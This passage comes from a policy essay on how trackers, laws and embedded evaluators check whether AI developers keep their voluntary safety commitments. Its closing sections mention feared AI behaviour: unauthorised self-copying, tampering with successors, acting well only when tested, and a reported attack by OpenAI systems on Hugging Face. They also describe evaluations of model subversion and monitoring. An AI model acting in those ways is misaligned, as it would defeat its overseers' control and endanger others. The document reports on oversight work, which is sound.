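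But the promise joins the two actions with "or", so Google, Adobe, Amazon, Meta and Inflection, which all got half marks, kept it in full. Inflection launched a pilot bounty but lost the other point because it had no existing programme to which it could have added AI. If either action had been enough for full marks, eight companies would have scored 100% and eight would have scored zero, and the average for the commitment would have been 50% instead of 34%. The signatories promised only one of the two actions, though a company that does both probably helps outside researchers more.

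Other points depended on how closely the scorers read a company's wording. One indicator is whether a company restricts access to model weights to staff who need it. Anthropic lost this point because its published policy describes tools for managing access without specifically mentioning weights. Google won it for access controls that admit only necessary personnel, though the researchers' one-line justification doesn't mention weights either.

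The choice of model also affected the scores. The July 2023 signatories made promises only about models more powerful than GPT-4 and everything else then on the market. The researchers scored every company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, and for Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a small model. Microsoft lost a point because its report on Phi-4 contains no results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, although its promises probably did not cover Phi-4.

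The researchers had to make these choices to score the commitments because the White House had not made them, so the choices don't show that the study was careless. The researchers also released all 480 scores with a reason for each, so anyone can dispute them.

### What a zero means

In this study, the researchers gave a company a point if they found a public statement from it that satisfied them, and a zero if they didn't. The scores don't directly measure what the company did.

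Salesforce reported running nineteen internal red-teaming exercises but got a zero for internal red-teaming, because its account didn't show that the exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security. The score would be the same whether Salesforce left those subjects out of the tests or only out of the write-up.

The full marks often rest on the company's own claims. OpenAI got a point for limiting access to its weights because it had described an internal system, AccessManager, that does this. Meta got nothing for insider-threat detection because it had only said it intended to introduce it. The distinction is sensible, but nobody from outside checked whether AccessManager works. Wang and colleagues also credited helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety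 organisations, although the researchers note that it also encrypts its platforms end to end, which hides child sexual exploitation from anyone trying to detect it.

A company earned a point for sharing information with the government only if it shared something that wasn't public and the researchers learned of this from public documents. A company that regularly briefed officials without any public record would therefore have scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point, through published agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

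Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments requires companies to publish anything. That commitment, on public reporting, accounts for seven of the thirty indicators. On the other 23, a company could keep its promises without disclosing that it had. The researchers still count silence against the company. They argue that it is appropriate to judge companies by what they disclose, because the commitments were public and high-profile and the companies have spoken in favour of transparency. They add that companies could probably disclose somewhat more without harming their security, profits or reputation. On weight security, at least one company satisfied each indicator without any apparent harm.

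The researchers concede that some silence is prudent. A company that explains how it catches disloyal employees also informs those employees, and a company that has shared secrets with a government may not be free to say so. Their argument works well as a rule about who should carry the burden of proof, since a company that took public credit for a promise can't reasonably complain when people ask to see the results. But silence is evidence of a breach only to the extent that companies in breach stay silent more often than companies that comply.

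Suppose, as in the earlier example, that A is 60% sure that B is complying, and that companies publish convincing proof 60% of the time when they keep a certain promise and 20% of the time when they break it. A point then raises A's belief to 82%, and a zero lowers it to 43%. For a secretive subject such as insider-threat detection, the two rates might be 10% and 5%, and a zero would lower A's belief only to 59%. These rates are invented, but for any plausible rates, a zero should be weak evidence of a broken promise when even companies that keep it rarely publish proof. The low scores for weight security, which attracted the most attention, are probably among the least informative about conduct.

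### The Seoul deadline

Part of the Seoul promise was much easier to check. Each signatory had agreed to publish a safety framework before the February 2025 summit in Paris. Anyone could look for the framework on the company's website, and a company that hadn't published one by the summit had broken its promise.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen original signatories after the 10 February deadline. It found that ten of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. Six organisations got an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B-. The Midas Project also found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, though it praised several frameworks for addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive models.

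METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the companies that have published a framework and records which of nine elements each framework contains. It gives no grades and doesn't examine whether companies follow their frameworks. METR counted twelve companies with a framework in March 2025, a month after the deadline, and its December edition also lists twelve. Ten of those on the December list are among the original sixteen Seoul signatories, and the other two are Magic, a start-up, and Nvidia. The six missing signatories are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, so the Midas Project's six Fs presumably went to companies with nothing to grade. The other four companies it failed, including Meta and xAI, would then have published something.

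All twelve frameworks in METR's December edition describe safeguards for releasing a model, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the policy. Elements that would cost a company money are rarer. Nine frameworks set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Only six do both, although the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too risky covered development as well as release. Those six, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, are also the only frameworks that contain all nine elements.

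Meta scores nine out of nine on METR's list, level with Anthropic, whereas the Midas Project put Anthropic first and counted Meta as a failure. Some of the difference may be due to timing, because METR's count came ten months later and companies revise their frameworks. But METR recorded whether a framework addresses a subject, while the Midas Project judged how well it does so. Meta's framework of February 2025 promised to protect its models from theft only as far as this was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". That counts as a security measure on a checklist, but a strict grader might say it promises very little because it lets Meta forgo protections that aren't commercially practicable.

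In its framework from the same month, Google also warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition is reasonable for a company in A's position, since holding back alone was the worst outcome in both versions of the game between A and B, but a grader who wants firm promises will mark it down as an escape clause. The clause would be more valuable if it specified what rivals had to do and who would decide whether they had done it.

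### The elections accord

In February 2024, twenty-seven technology companies signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI content in elections. It contained eight commitments, such as detecting fake material, labelling it and teaching the public to recognise it. A year later, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed what the signatories had reported (*Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI*, 2025).

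Unlike the study by Wang and colleagues, the Brennan Center's assessment drew on companies' answers to direct questions. About 85% of the companies answered a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024. Fewer than half accepted an invitation that September to post an update on the accord's website, and twelve of the 27 answered the Brennan Center's own request in December. Warner may have received more replies because senators can hold hearings. On average, the companies' reports covered about two thirds of the eight commitments.

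For the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), reviewers rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met, using the company's best showing from the three opportunities. They assumed good faith and did not check any claim. A rating of "not met" could mean that a company did nothing or that it reported nothing, and 65.5% of these ratings went to companies that had not submitted a report. Anthropic was rated "not met" on public education because its letter to Senator Warner covered seven commitments but left that one out.

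The reviewers gave their top rating to detailed reports. On the accord's website, Google said that it supported media literacy efforts, and the reviewers rated its public education commitment as partly met. Google told Senator Warner about election information panels, €25 million for media literacy and support for a fact-checking fund, and the reviewers rated the same commitment as met, although Google's conduct was the same in both cases. A company will do well under such a system if it has more to report or if it has a diligent public affairs office.

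Counting silence against a company is easier to defend here than in the White House study. Transparency toward the public was one of the accord's eight commitments, so a signatory that ignored all three requests broke at least that one. Companies also had few reasons for secrecy, because work such as a campaign to teach voters about fake videos is not confidential.

Asking directly doesn't always help, however. The Brennan Center's December request also asked White House signatories about their 2023 promises. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, called security a company-wide priority and described how Amazon encrypts its customers' data, but did not mention protecting model weights. In its reply, which the Brennan Center released with Amazon's, Google wrote under a heading for the weight-security commitment that it stores its models on its own infrastructure, where central security teams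 support them, and that it had launched a coalition on AI security. It gave no information about an insider-threat programme or about who can access the weights, two of the three things Wang and colleagues looked for. A verifier could have asked to see the list of people with access to the weights.

### Where the graders agree

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did comparatively well in both the White House study and the elections review, and Anthropic came second in one ranking and first in another. Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier inquiry by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, who asked the first seven White House signatories in 2024 what they had done. Six replied, and she found progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on information sharing and outside reporting of flaws. Both Wang and colleagues and the Brennan Center attribute much of the uncertainty to the texts, because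 neither the White House commitments nor the accord specified what evidence would show that a company had complied. The Brennan Center proposes that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits, overseen by a board of academics and civil society experts, which would keep auditors from depending on a single client.

Agreement is strongest on questions that need no interpretation, such as whether a document exists or whether a company replied to a letter. It is weaker when a grader has to judge a document's quality. The reviewers also handled similar problems differently. When a promise didn't fit a company's business, Wang and colleagues usually awarded the point, while the Brennan Center left the promise out. The Brennan Center read the accord strictly where its language was binding and leniently where it only gave examples, whereas Wang and colleagues treated two alternatives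 as two requirements. Each choice is defensible, and each moves the results by several points. The difference between Anthropic's 80.0% and Google's 76.7% is a single indicator, which is too small to read much into. OpenAI and Apple differ by 21 indicators, and no reasonable change to the rubric would eliminate that difference.

### What the companies would have done anyway

Each of these scores describes, at a single point in time, companies that had signed commitments, and none shows that signing or being watched changed what the companies did.

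In the White House study, Wang and colleagues gave some points for conduct that predates the commitments of July 2023 and so can't have resulted from them. Salesforce got its point for protecting children by taking part in an industry task force, and the supporting source dates from 2019. Meta got two of its points for a climate research partnership and a free AI course that it had announced in 2022. Wang and colleagues were right to award these points, since a company can keep a promise by carrying on as before. But the average of 53.3% therefore mixes what companies did because of their promises with what they were already doing.

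The gap between early and late signatories has the same problem. Wang and colleagues think the July group probably scored higher because its business already fitted the commitments better. The White House had gone first to the companies with the most advanced models, which already had safety teams, red-teamers and technical reports. This selection effect would produce a similar gap even if the commitments had changed nothing. It is less likely that the July group did better because it had longer to comply, since the two groups signed only two months apart and both had more than fifteen months before the cut-off.

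For a better test, the researchers could have applied the same rubric to developers that never signed, such as xAI and Mistral AI, or to the signatories' own documents from early 2023. They could also have looked for promises by the same companies that nobody was tracking. These comparisons would be imperfect, since companies that refuse to sign differ from those that agree, but a large jump after signing among the signatories alone would be hard to dismiss. A single round of scores also goes out of date. By July 2026 the largest developers had weakened key safety commitments, according to a Future of Life Institute report covered in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

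The Seoul deadline offers the best hint of an actual effect. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks. By March 2025 it counted twelve companies with one, and Meta had published its framework only days before the summit. So many companies probably wouldn't have finished in the same few months without a deadline. The deadline came from company promises that the British and South Korean governments had announced, and anyone could quickly check whether a company had published a framework. The Midas Project's grades appeared too late to have caused the rush, but the companies may well have expected someone to count which of them had published.

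## What companies did after outsiders reported a shortfall

Several rounds of scores might show whether scoring changed anything, which one round can't. Two groups of trackers have graded AI developers repeatedly since 2023. A few individual complaints are also documented well enough to follow from the criticism to the company's response.

### What companies disclosed when researchers asked

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) was designed to encourage developers to share more, as well as to measure what they already shared. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model on which people build other products.) The index has 100 indicators, worth a point each, on subjects from training data to usage policies. In October 2023 it scored ten developers on their public documents, and they averaged 37 points.

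*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), the second edition, published in May 2024, kept the same indicators but asked companies to report on each one. Fourteen developers did so, and the average score rose to 58. All eight developers that took part in both rounds improved, by an average of 19 points. OpenAI gained one point, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, gained 50. Two of the original ten companies, Cohere and Inflection AI, declined to take part.

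Most of the rise came from information that developers released when asked. On average, they released new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without it, the average would have been about 44. AI21 Labs published its first model card, a document describing a model and its tests. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days. Some other disclosures were less impressive. Several companies gained points on labour practices by stating that they didn't use outside workers to prepare data. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn an inaccurate tool for detecting machine-written text and so had no way to detect text written by GPT-4.

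It is less clear that embarrassment had much effect. In 2024, the eight returning developers scored only one point higher than the six newcomers, and the gap should have been much larger if poor scores in 2023 had shamed companies into openness. The comparison doesn't rule shame out, because the newcomers may also have read the first edition, and a larger share of them release their model weights (three of six, against three of the eight returning developers), which tends to go with higher scores. But the newcomers can't have been responding to a low score of their own. Some developers told the researchers that they took part because customers wanted the information.

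Bommasani and colleagues cite a stronger result from another part of AI. A study of three companies' face-recognition systems in 2017 found that they worked much worse for some demographic groups than for others. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later, those three companies had narrowed the gap considerably, while two companies not in the first study had gaps about as large as the original ones. General progress in the technology would presumably have helped all five, so the criticism probably contributed to the improvement. Because the researchers tested the products directly, a company couldn't improve its result by writing a better document.

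The third edition of the transparency index brought the average back down to 40.69. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, had rewritten the test, however. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Some had become stricter. A company could once earn a point with any clear description of its model's abilities, but it now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The researchers contacted 23 companies, only seven of which prepared reports, and wrote the reports on another six themselves. Six companies appear in all three editions:

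| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |

The harder test can't explain all of the decline. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft as the provider of its computing power, but in 2025 it didn't name a provider. Meta had published a list of behaviours that its Llama 2 model should avoid but published nothing similar for Llama 4. Both companies had by then been scored twice, so any pressure from the index wasn't enough to keep them disclosing the kinds of information they had disclosed before.

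The clearest evidence that scoring can change disclosure comes from within the 2025 round. Wan and colleagues sent all 13 companies their provisional scores and invited a response. Over the following weeks, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points. The questions, companies and models stayed the same, so the rise can't be explained by a new test or new products. A small part of it came from the scorers applying their criteria more consistently, and some of the clarifications presumably pointed to documents that were already public.

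The same exchange also led companies to disclose more about how they protect their model weights, the area with the worst result in the White House study. Wang and colleagues had found no public information on this from 11 of 16 companies. A year later, Wan and colleagues credited eight of 13 companies with disclosing their measures against theft, and they attribute the improvement partly to new disclosures prompted by their own index. The two studies covered different companies and asked somewhat different questions, but some companies had evidently stayed silent less because of security than because nobody had asked persistently enough. Anthropic and Google both received credit, though both had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Publishing a list of measures doesn't show that either company protects its weights better than before.

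### Four rounds of safety grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their safety practices. The United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert* covered the first edition, from December 2024. The later grades come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025), *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index* (July 2026).

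| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | D | F | D | D- |

Five of the six companies improved between the first two editions, but the institute also revised its indicators. Since then the leader, Anthropic, has hardly moved, scoring 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in 2026, but its score dropped by only about 0.03, which could easily result from one reviewer grading more strictly.

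Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time since the first edition, did not return the institute's survey. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that five of eight companies had answered the survey in December 2025. In 2026, five of nine did. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company can improve its grade slightly by responding. Another indicator is whether the company has endorsed a call, which the institute promotes, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A developer with excellent safeguards could therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

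The 2026 reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. But the first four had also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Repeated grading had not prevented this. Getting a company to publish a longer framework is easier than getting it to keep a promise that might force it to give up a release.

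### Complaints and responses

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, explaining that the release was experimental. After criticism in the press, it published a short card on 16 April and a fuller report at the end of the month. On 29 August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it and to commit to a timetable for its safety reports. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Wan and colleagues did not include Google among the four companies they credited with publishing risk test results at release.

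Google's conduct later changed. In November 2025 it published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day of release, even though it labelled the release a preview and had used a similar label to excuse its delay in March. The parliamentarians' letter can't explain all of the change, because Google had already published a card on time for another version of Gemini 2.5 on 1 August, four weeks before the letter. The press criticism in April may have helped, and so may the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Google signed the code, which took effect on 2 August.

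xAI missed a deadline that it had set for itself. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework that applied only to future models and promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May that the date had passed. xAI published the final framework on 20 August, along with a model card for Grok 4, which it had released in July. It had signed part of the EU code a few weeks earlier, and the timing fits that legal deadline better than it fits a complaint made in May. The new framework also seems to have had little effect on decisions. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about releasing a model.

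OpenAI responded much faster in May 2024, when journalists revealed that departing staff could lose their shares under its exit agreements if they criticised the company. Within about a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce those terms. It later published its full whistleblowing policy, and according to the Future of Life Institute, in July 2025 it was still the only company in the index to have done so. This is the clearest change of conduct among the three cases. The critics also had the best evidence in this case because they had obtained the agreements themselves, so OpenAI couldn't reply that its wording was ambiguous or that a report was on its way. Publicity was not the only pressure on OpenAI, which also had angry employees, a possible legal problem and a need to keep recruiting.

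### Anthropic rewrites its promise

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework dating from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. A later version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without comparable ones, but required it to then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

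Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to stop even if its competitors did not. Whether Anthropic holds back now depends much more on what competitors do and on its own judgement of the risks and benefits. In exchange, the company promised a public roadmap of safety goals, regular reports on the risks of its models, and more review by outsiders. These commitments give outside witnesses more to examine than the old policy did.

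Supporters of the change inside the company argued that the old policy implied Anthropic would soon have to protect its model weights from state-backed hackers. Its models might need that protection within about two years, and the supporters saw no way to achieve it in that time without a pause that could last for years. They argued that such a pause might not improve safety, because rivals would carry on. They also doubted that it would persuade governments, because the evidence was likely to remain unclear for a long time. Anthropic had switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from its models was low, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

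They added that rigid promises can distort safety work, because staff might concentrate on the measures the policy named and neglect dull, general improvements to security. But the employee who led the revision believed that the old policy had made Anthropic do things it would not otherwise have done. For example, its defences against users seeking help with chemical and biological weapons needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and the written promise helped to secure it. An insider's account of their own policy is not neutral evidence, but this one is more believable because the insider wanted to abandon the promise.

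Critics called the revision a breach. Anthropic employees had told outsiders, repeatedly and sometimes scornfully, that the policy committed the company to pausing. Some people had judged the company, or decided to work there, partly on that basis. The old exception applied when someone else had already crossed the line, but critics read the new text as allowing Anthropic to cross it first. Several of them still thought that the old promise was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to admit this openly before a release forced it to. They argued that a company should face consequences for breaking a promise even when it has good reasons.

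The company's defenders are right that the policy always allowed revisions, and Anthropic published this one with its reasons, as the Seoul commitments require, so it did not violate the text. But a promise's credibility depends on what it leads others to expect, and by that standard the critics have the stronger argument. Developer B, deciding whether to hold back, would have learned in February that A's promise had only described what A intended to do at the time.

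### When the company can change the text

Companies can get around even a very good witness by amending their commitments. Suppose a verifier catches 90% of breaches but judges each company only against the text in force at the time. If half of the companies that want to do something the text forbids amend it first, the verifier will catch only 45% of the conduct that worried the other developers.

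A countersigner or tracker can partly remedy this by keeping dated copies of every version, comparing them line by line, and judging a company against the old text as well as the new one. Reporting each weakened promise separately also helps, because a summary grade can easily hide it. In the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's index after Anthropic's revision, the reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" and recommended that Anthropic reverse its retreat on pausing. Yet Anthropic's overall score fell by only 0.01, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B-. The panel was grading the whole framework, and much of the rest had presumably improved.

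Publicity after the fact doesn't stop a company from amending its commitment whenever it likes. When a countersigner first agrees to host a commitment, it could ask for terms such as ninety days' notice before the company loosens a threshold, or a rule that the looser version can't apply to a model already in training. Notice would give rivals time to respond before the company gained anything from the change. It would also make sudden amendments look suspicious, which would help a witness who can't see why a company made one. The Seoul commitments set no such waiting period.

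### Turning a finding into a cost

Axios described the retreat from pause promises as a sign that the companies' voluntary system was eroding before governments had created a durable alternative. Some pieces of an alternative exist, and they attach a legal penalty to what a company has published about itself.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. They must publish any material change to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days. They must also publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which can be up to $1 million per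 violation. New York and Illinois have passed related laws, and the Future of Life Institute now shows these to its reviewers alongside California's.

When a tracker catches a company ignoring its own framework, the company may now be violating SB 53, whereas before the law it risked only embarrassment. The Midas Project alleged such a violation by OpenAI in February 2026. OpenAI had rated its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also operate autonomously for long periods. It did not withdraw the model. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can take such a dispute to court, so neither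 a tracker nor a rival developer can settle it.

Even for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, and so earns about $1.4 million a day, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue. If a witness has a 30% chance of finding a breach and the attorney general sues over half of the breaches found, that company's expected fine is at most $150,000, or less than three hours' revenue. The leading developers are many times larger, and the prospect of having to hand over internal documents in a lawsuit probably deters them more than the fine does.

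A penalty for breaking one's own framework also gives every developer the law covers a reason to write a vaguer one. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, though the law may not have been the cause, since people inside the company had been pushing for the change for about a year. The 2026 reviewers also found that many frameworks lacked measurable thresholds. Legislators can avoid the problem by requiring particular safeguards or checks themselves. California moved in that direction in September 2026 by passing the first law on standards for AI audits, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

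The Federal Trade Commission has a broader power that doesn't depend on a law about AI. Federal law forbids deceptive business practices, and the agency treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. The agency could act against a company that advertised strict limits on access to its model weights but had none, or one that claimed to have run tests it had skipped. A broken promise about the future is a harder case, especially if the company meant it at the time and announced when it changed its mind. The agency would also have to show that customers cared about the promise, and a promise to pause development probably matters more to campaigners and prospective employees than to people choosing a chatbot.

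The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It more often obtains an order that binds the company for years, then seeks penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The penalty can be large, but it may come seven years after the order, and by then a frontier developer will have released many generations of models.

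In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Such an inquiry can end without an accusation. State officials have gone further with the same kind of law. Eight attorneys general have sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*), although that case concerns the product and not a broken safety pledge.

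Trackers reward a company for describing its safeguards in detail, whereas deception law penalises false descriptions and generally does not penalise a company for publishing none. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise a developer to publish less, unless a statute such as SB 53 makes publication compulsory. When a company does publish a detailed claim, the legal risk makes the claim more believable, and an official with a subpoena can demand internal records that trackers have no access to.

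## What evaluators inside AI companies were allowed to see and say

Without a subpoena, an outsider sees a developer's internal records only if the developer agrees to share them. For years, developers have let outsiders test their models, but usually late in development. Starting with GPT-4, OpenAI gave independent groups early versions of its models before release. By GPT-5, these groups were checking how long the model could work alone, whether it would deceive its overseers, and how much it could help with hacking or laboratory work.

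Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers, thinks that testing a nearly finished model misses too much, and its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. Some of the worst things a model could do, such as running copies of itself without permission or tampering with its successor, could happen inside the company long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model is running and how staff respond to an alarm. Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave well during it. Apollo's main example is an incident in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development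 than they used to test.

The first two reasons seem right. The third is weaker as a case for moving inside, because a model can recognise an embedded evaluator's test too. What the evaluator gains is the chance to read records of what the model did on ordinary days. (Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion.)

A further reason matters more for promises. If developer B has promised to stop training at a certain threshold, or to limit who can copy its model weights, a tester can examine the finished model for a year without learning whether B did either, because these are facts about the company rather than about the model.

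For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report that could disclose only the non-public facts the companies had approved. It assessed companies rather than individual models, and planned to repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for model releases.

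### The September pledges

In September 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, and named METR as an example (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company was keeping to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the company's models and how it trained them. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise about the pace of development. He committed Anthropic to it at once, without waiting for competitors.

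Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei's pledge and the public reaction to the Hugging Face attack presumably put some pressure on him. This is a rare case of one developer matching a rival's unconditional promise within days.

Neither man's phrase defines access very precisely, because employees at the same company have different levels of it. A researcher at a frontier developer can usually try unreleased models, read colleagues' messages and ask them questions in person. An accountant there may only be able to ask questions. A company that wants to honour the pledge while giving evaluators little access can choose an employee with little access as its standard.

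Ten days later, OpenAI set out four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle is that assessors should give the company time to fix the problems they find before publishing them. Security researchers commonly do the same for software companies, which makes sense when criminals could exploit a flaw. But the delay means that readers learn about a problem late, possibly after the affected model has gone out of use.

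### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and had begun talking to Hugging Face and others. Anthropic uses evaluators because it wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything behind them. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and give the public their conclusions.

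The team has six METR employees, who use Anthropic's equipment and have a workspace in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, which is a fairly high standard for "employee-like" access. METR may publish what it finds, and Anthropic says it can't veto the findings.

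Anthropic has a contractual right to redact material from the evaluator's public report. The right covers only categories of sensitive information that the two sides defined in advance, but Anthropic decides whether a given fact belongs in one of them, which makes the limit much weaker.

### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI plans to give them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models, depending on what each assessment requires.

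Apollo Research has the largest announced team. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working within OpenAI for four months on subversion, Apollo's term for a model undermining the alignment or control of itself or its successors. They will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice it.

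METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. They have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI approves each team member, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the review. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce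 will publish its requests and any refusals.

Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, has a different job. It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair. The work may be very useful, but an evaluator that reports mainly to its client isn't much of an outside witness.

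The three arrangements with the most detailed public terms compare as follows.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | A team that OpenAI approves |
| Duration | "Ongoing", in Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Systems | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors use them | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
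| Redactions | Anthropic decides what falls into agreed categories | OpenAI may request them for confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for non-public material |
| Further limits on publication | No veto over findings | Facts from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
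| What the evaluator may say about the limits | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them | How redactions and refused confirmations affect the conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected the conclusions |

Transluce's last restriction weakens part of the case for embedding evaluators. Apollo argued that some of the gravest dangers arise while a model is still inside the company, and Transluce may examine at least one such model without publishing any results about it. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redactions. The committee could act on the findings if it takes its job seriously, but rival developers will not see them.

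### The right to say what is missing

Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot. Readers can learn a good deal from such explanations.

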